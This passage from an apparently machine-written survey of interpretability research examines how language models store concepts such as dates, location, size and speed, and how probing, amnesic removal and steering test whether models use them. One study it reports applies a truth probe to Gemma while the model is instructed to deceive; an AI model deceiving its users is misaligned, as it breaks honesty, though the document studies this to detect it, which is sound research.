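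Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in the smallest GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B. They looked for features that don't break down into simpler ones. A feature combining latitude and longitude breaks down because the two can vary independently, and a feature covering breeds of dog breaks down because each breed is a separate alternative. To find features that don't break down in either way, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries by direction and scored the groups. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century ranked in the top 30 of 1,000.

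Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, and nonlinear in another, because that subspace has more than one dimension. The circles affect larger models' answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 of 144 questions such as "What month is four months from January?", and Llama 3 8B answered 143. Moving the activation to another point on the circle changed the answer to match. GPT-2 got only 10 right, about as many as by guessing, even though its activations also contained a circle of months.

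Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind. They don't know whether models have few of them or the search missed them.

The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced in May, finds curves without assuming their shape. An ordinary regression predicts a fixed label *z*, such as a year. The Manifold Probe also learns a smooth function *f* of the label, choosing *f*, *w* and *b* together to minimise

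Σᵢ (*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *w·h*ᵢ − *b*)² + a penalty on large weights + a penalty on sharp bends in *f*

The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training examples, because otherwise *f* = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer. The method then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If months were stored in a perfect circle, it would find the cosine and sine of each month's angle.

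Modell applied it to Llama-2-7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. For dates, the function that decoded best was nearly the year itself, so an ordinary linear probe lost little. The other functions showed that the years followed a curve through several dimensions, which let linear readouts roughly separate the decades. For places, the best function decoded better than either latitude or longitude, and after a rotation many of the functions picked out individual states. Location therefore decodes well even though its representation has a fairly complicated shape.

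Nobody has published a Manifold Probe for size or speed. Such a probe could show whether a model stores the logarithm of an animal's length more clearly than the length itself, or whether it has a readable feature for "medium-sized". The main obstacle is a lack of data. Modell thinks large models might require tens of thousands of examples, many more than most lists of rated animals contain.

### Straight lines on another scale

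For physical quantities, a simpler possibility is that the model may use a different scale from the label's. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) tested which of several shapes best fits the activations for a concept. For each shape, the method finds a linear projection that makes the distances between activations best match the distances between points on the shape, then measures the mismatch on held-out examples.

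In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, Tiblias and colleagues found that activations for calendar dates best fitted a circle, those for durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line, and those for cities fitted a sphere better than a plane. On the logarithmic line, the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a month to half a year. They caution that the logarithmic fit might have come from how they spaced their labels, which was also logarithmic, and that several shapes often fitted almost equally well.

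Length, mass and speed are quantities like duration, so models may well store them logarithmically too. If a model stored the logarithm of length perfectly, for things spread evenly on a log scale from 1 centimetre to 10 metres, a linear probe for length in centimetres would have an R² of 0.62, while one for the logarithm would have an R² of 1. Researchers can avoid this loss by training the probe to predict the logarithm. Logarithmic storage can't explain low scores on a two-way test of big against small, because taking the logarithm doesn't change which things are above a threshold.

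### Axes that several concepts share

In the last mechanism, a probe fitted to size ratings could partly measure strength, because people tend to rate the same things as strong and big. This doesn't require a weak or curved direction. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three: how good, how strong and how active something is.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They studied token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer runs, so their results concern words without context. For each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, they built an axis from ten pairs of antonyms and projected 301 words onto it. The projections correlated with people's ratings of the words at 0.3 to 0.7,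 depending on the scale.

Three components (combined axes chosen to capture as much variance as possible) explained 40% to 55% of the variance in the 28 projections, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. In all three models, the scales from fast to slow and from excited to calm were among the biggest contributors to the third component. Words at one end of this component included "rapid" and "danger", and words at the other included "calm" and "slow".

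This is the closest thing to a result on speed in a language model. It suggests that a speed probe may partly measure how lively or exciting something is. Such a probe would correctly rank a tornado above a chair, but it would rank satellites too low because they are fast but not lively, and toddlers too high because they are lively but not fast.

Shared axes also make the interference worse than in the earlier calculation. Kozlowski and colleagues found that many pairs of scales had a cosine similarity between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means perpendicular. If an active feature of strength 1 has a similarity of 0.2 to a weak concept, it shifts the concept's readout by 0.2, which is two thirds of the concept's strength of 0.3.

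The overlap appears to be part of what the words mean. Transforming the embeddings to push the directions apart lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Shifting a word's embedding along one scale also changed the models' answers about other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the scales' directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the 1-billion-parameter model, the average change was about 10 percentage points.

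Still, 45% to 60% of the variance lies on axes other than the three components, so the scales keep a good deal of distinct information. The results also come from starting vectors, and later layers may separate speed from liveliness after processing the rest of the sentence.

### Why nonlinear probes often do no better

If a model stored size with a sign flip or a sharp curve, a small neural network should decode it better than a linear probe. In published comparisons on language models, such networks often do little or no better than linear probes, and in PoolBench they did worse on the hardest concepts.

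These results are weaker evidence about size and speed than they might seem. Gurnee and Tegmark tested places and dates, and Li and Subramani tested grammatical form. Linear probes already decode all of these well, so a neural network had little room to improve on them. The low PoolBench scores may come from its paired passages. Li and Subramani also found a large gap between linear and neural network probes for dictionary forms, which shows that models trained on text can hold information in a less linear form.

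A neural network probe also needs enough data. With 768 inputs and 64 hidden units, its first layer alone has about 49,000 weights. If such a probe failed to beat a linear probe after training on 179 words, the result would be almost no evidence about how the model stores size.

Even a well-trained nonlinear probe might do no better than a linear one if the concept were faint or shared an axis with another. If the concept's direction is faint, both probes are subject to the same interference. In Garg and colleagues' theory, a nonlinear decoder can remove much of that interference, but it would have to work out which of thousands of features are active, which a small probe is unlikely to learn. If the concepts share an axis, the nonlinear probe can't separate size from strength unless the activations contain other information that distinguishes them.

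The missing gaps are therefore evidence mainly against sign flips and strong curves. If storage explains the middling scores on size, a faint direction or a shared axis seems more likely.

### Tests for size and speed

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Evidence on size | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint direction | scores rise with the model's width and fall when more is going on in the sentence | none | none |
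| Direction depends on the category | probes within a category beat a single probe for all, even with equal amounts of data | indirect and mostly against sign flips: Grand and colleagues' single axis, in static embeddings | no separate result |
| Curve or different scale | changing the label, for instance to a logarithm, raises the score | none; durations look logarithmic | none; frequencies look logarithmic |
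| Shared axis | the score falls sharply on things where the two properties disagree | human ratings link size with strength | fast–slow shares a component with excited–calm in Gemma 3's token embeddings |

A single dataset could test most of these predictions. People would rate several hundred animals, vehicles and tools for size, speed, strength and liveliness, and a researcher would fit probes for these ratings to the activations of a small model and a wider one. The most useful items would be high on one property and low on another, such as a hot-air balloon (big but weak) or an ant (small but strong for its size). If a size probe ranked the balloon above the ant but did much worse on such items than on the rest, its output would depend on strength as well as size.

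The comparison within categories should use the probes' typical errors instead of R², because things of one kind vary less in size. Comparing the directions of the fitted probes would also work, but with a few hundred words and 768 weights, two probes for the same direction could differ considerably by chance. Splitting one category in half and fitting a probe to each half would show how much difference to expect by chance.

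## Whether a model uses the concepts that a probe can decode

Even if researchers knew how a model stores size, its output might not depend on that information. All four explanations concern what a probe can read, and a model could use a concept that decodes badly or not use one that decodes well. To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers remove the concept's direction from the activations or move the activations along it, then measure how the output changes.

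### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed the best-known removal test:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project its direction *w* out of every activation, using *h*′ = *h* − (*w·h* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*. Every *h*′ then has the same reading on that probe.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left and project out its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common label.
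4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how much worse its predictions are.

The invented animal table shows why one projection may not be enough to remove a concept. Projecting out the size probe's direction, (1, −1), puts *mouse* at (0.5, 0.5), *seahorse* at (1.5, 1.5), *ox* at (2, 2) and *dolphin* at (3, 3). A threshold between 1.5 and 2 still separates small from large, because size was added along (2, 1) and part of that vector remains. A second projection removes size, but it also removes location, because it sets every activation to zero. If the later layers used only location, their output would become the same for every animal, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they had been using size.

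Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, which should do less damage than removing the concept if the concept matters. The other gives the removed labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains the model's last step. If this restores performance, the missing concept can account for the damage.

They altered the final activations of BERT-base, an encoder with about 110 million parameters, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

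| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction, unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy. BERT may have used them in earlier layers but not in the last one. In a harder version of the test that hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

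Amnesic probing can remove much more than the target concept. To remove information about grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to project out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions harmed BERT nearly as much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three properties. For two of them, the original method did less harm than removing the same number of random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT used those properties.

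A gentler method, mean projection, removes only one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. In the animal table, that direction is (2, 1). Projecting it out gives *mouse* and *ox* identical activations, and does the same for *seahorse* and *dolphin*, so size is gone and location is intact. In BERT, mean projection of fine-grained parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while random removal left it at 93.9%, so BERT does seem to use parts of speech. But removing coarse parts of speech this way lowered accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 32 in the original study, so most of the original drop probably came from damage to other information.

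### Moving an activation along a direction

The other test, steering, adds a multiple of a direction *d* to the residual stream while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

If the model uses the concept, its output should change as α grows. The choice of *d* matters here too. Adding (2, 1) to *mouse* gives the activation for *ox*, which is large and also lives on land. Adding half the size probe's weights, (0.5, −0.5), raises the size reading by the same amount but lowers the location reading by 1.5, so any change in the output might come from location rather than size.

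*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that probing and steering together make a stronger test than either alone, because a direction can pass one and fail the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the truth perfectly, yet small steps along its direction had no effect on behaviour in two setups. In one setup, the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any dose, so the underlying rate of truthful answers was very probably below 0.3%. However, the model hadn't answered truthfully before the intervention either, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

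### Tracing what feeds the probe and what feeds the output

Removing a whole direction doesn't show which of the model's computations put the concept there. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced these computations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They built difference-of-means probes for four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept. On held-out examples, where random guessing would be 50% accurate, the toxicity probes were 90.0% accurate on Gemma and 90.9% on Llama. The truthfulness probes were 88.2% accurate on Gemma and 55.2% on Llama.

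To trace the computations, the researchers approximated the nonlinear part of each layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces a layer's output from a few active features. With the remaining nonlinear steps held fixed, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score and to the score of the model's most likely next token on each prompt. They then removed the features that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the next token's score, or to both, using 50 prompts per concept.

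In the table, each pair of figures is the probe's score after the removal and the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Model and concept | Original probe score | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |
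| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10; 0% | 0.43; 100% | 0.67; 78% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11; 0% | 0.09; 100% | 0.08; 17% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery for encoding a concept is separable from the machinery for producing output. Their toxicity results for Gemma support this well. Removing the probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing a single next token, while removing the output-only features changed every token but barely changed the score. The truthfulness results for Gemma support it much less, since the probe's score fell by only 29% and a quarter of the tokens changed. The truthfulness results for Llama are very weak evidence because that probe was barely more accurate than guessing.

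The way they sorted the features also makes part of the result unsurprising, because removing a feature that contributes little to the next token is unlikely to change that token. The more informative result is that the probes depend quite a lot on features that also feed the output. In Gemma, removing these shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 and the truthfulness score by 39, compared with 61 and 12 for the probe-only features.

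"Output" here also means a single token. The most likely word after an insult may be the same whether or not the model has detected the insult, and toxicity could still affect what the model writes several sentences later. The toxicity probe may also track something simpler than toxicity. Much of its signal in Gemma came from two first-layer features, one that responds to insults about people's intelligence and one that responds to expletives and slurs.

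### Combinations that nobody expected a model to store

Probes can also decode combinations of features that seem to have no purpose. The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Slowness in the animal table is the XOR of "large" and "aquatic", so no linear probe could decode it there. If an XOR is linearly decodable from a model's activations, the activations must therefore contain more than the two separate features.

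An interpretability researcher who doubted that models would linearly represent XORs of arbitrary features tested Llama-2-13B on true and false statements about cities. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained "not". The model has no obvious need for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which holds when exactly one of the two is true, but a linear probe on layer 14 decoded it almost perfectly. A probe with access to only the separate features could get 75% by predicting that the XOR holds whenever either feature is present, which is wrong only when both are. When the researcher shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat 75%, so the effect depends on what the model learned in training.

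The researcher and several commenters proposed explanations:

- The model has many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with the combination, and the probe adds them up. The researcher thought this the most likely explanation, without being satisfied with it.
- The features interfere. If some of the same attention heads carry "Alice" and "not", the model represents each one a little differently when the other is present, and a consistent difference is enough for a probe.
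- The model computes many combinations in its early layers because later layers may need some of them. A combination with "not" could well be useful.

A commenter's simulation with small random networks somewhat supports the interference idea. In it, XORs became decodable only when the input repeated the same features many times, as transformers often do. It's uncertain how general the result is. Another commenter tried product reviews on a different model and got at most 75% accuracy, which is what a probe would get without any XOR.

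The first two explanations would make a concept decodable even if the model never uses it. They also suggest how a size probe fitted only to animals could go wrong on vehicles. If a model's activations contain "large XOR vehicle", this feature matches "large" for every animal and is its opposite for every vehicle. The animal data can't distinguish the two features, so the probe may pick up some of each.

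### Directions that change the output

Many decodable directions affect what a model does. Editing the decoded representations changed the Othello network's moves and Mistral 7B's answers about months, and the causality scores of linear relational embeddings count successful edits of this kind. Static-embedding baselines can't show whether a direction affects a model's behavior, including whether emotion directions steer it, because static embeddings have no later layers to influence.

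*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used removal rather than steering to measure how much of one direction matters. The study applied a published truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (9 billion parameters) while the model judged factual statements under instructions to deceive. It used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 dictionary entries, then ranked the entries by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 entries were in the top 200 of both rankings, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

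Removing 16 entries that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal number of entries that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Most of the changes were in the same direction. When the researchers removed 16 shared entries on a set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True". These results are good evidence that part of what the probe reads helps determine the answer.

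The evidence that the model doesn't use the rest is weaker. Even the entries that ranked high only for the probe changed six times as many answers as random entries did. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the entries on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only entries narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

### When the probe and the answers disagree

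A low probe score is equally weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. The Othello network predicted legal moves and OLMo-7B answered most questions about constellations, even though linear methods captured the relevant information poorly. Similarly, a model might correctly answer that a horse is bigger than a dog even if a size probe does badly on both words. The probe may use the wrong layer or scale, or the model may compute the comparison only when it is needed to answer a question.

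Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied a related property, the size of numbers. They asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². Linear probes on the activations at the end of the question were 93.5% to 98.9% accurate. The models' own answers were 50% to 70% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

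The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples, whereas each model saw one worked example. The gap may therefore not mean that the models have knowledge they don't use. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number whatever its value, so they may not have understood the task. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the answers from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's loss raised it to 95%, which suggests that a clearer internal comparison helps a model answer, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse.

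The study also shows that a probe can miss information if it is applied at the wrong position in the text. Yuchi and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted each number's logarithm from the activation at that number. When the two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing these predictions was no better than guessing. A classifier applied to the activation at the end of the question did much better in four of the seven models, presumably because those models had compared the numbers by then. The choice of training examples also mattered. In Mistral-7B, a regression trained on both ordinary and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998, but one trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation.

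Among the seven models, those with better probe results in the first three layers answered more accurately. When a concept is decodable early, more of the later layers can use it, so the layer where it first becomes decodable may predict behaviour better than its highest probe score at any layer. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from seven models.

Yao and colleagues' size tests showed a similar mismatch in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In small models, decodability and behaviour can also diverge during training. Wang and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but word frequency stayed easy to decode. The model may still have used frequency as one influence among many. Wang and colleagues also warn that high Concept Energy isn't evidence that the model uses a concept.

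### A causal comparison of location, action, size and speed

To compare the four concepts, a researcher would need questions about things the probes also cover, with some that depend on each concept. Examples are which of two cities is farther north, what a person in a sentence is doing, and which of two animals is larger or faster. The model has to answer these well above chance before any intervention, or there will be no accuracy for the intervention to reduce. Small models may fall short of this on many questions, in which case it would be better to measure how much more probability the model gives to the right answer than to the wrong one.

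The next step is to remove each concept by mean projection, using the same number of directions for each, and to compare the result with random removal:

share of performance lost = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after concept removal) / (accuracy after random removal − chance)

In an invented example, each question has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy on size questions is 78% after random removal and 60% after the removal of size, so the share of above-chance accuracy lost is 18/28 = 0.64. Accuracy on location questions is 89% after random removal and 85% after the removal of location, so the share lost is 4/39 = 0.10. The model would depend much more on its linear representation of size, even if location had the better probe score.

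Removing the size direction should also lower accuracy on size questions more than on speed questions. If accuracy falls equally on both, the direction probably carries something that the two concepts share, such as how strong or lively a thing is. The removal has to cover every layer and token from which the model could recover the concept, because attention may already have copied it elsewhere. The test should also be repeated within each category. If the size direction reverses between animals and vehicles, the average difference between large and small things could be close to zero, and removing it would have no effect even if the model relied heavily on size.

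For steering, the fairest step size for each concept is the distance between the average activations of its two classes. For size, these classes would be small and large things, with the same mix of categories in each. A fixed step size would be a large change for a faintly stored concept and a small one for a strongly stored concept. The researcher would then measure how much steering each concept changes the relative probability of the two answers, and check that answers about the other three concepts stay the same.
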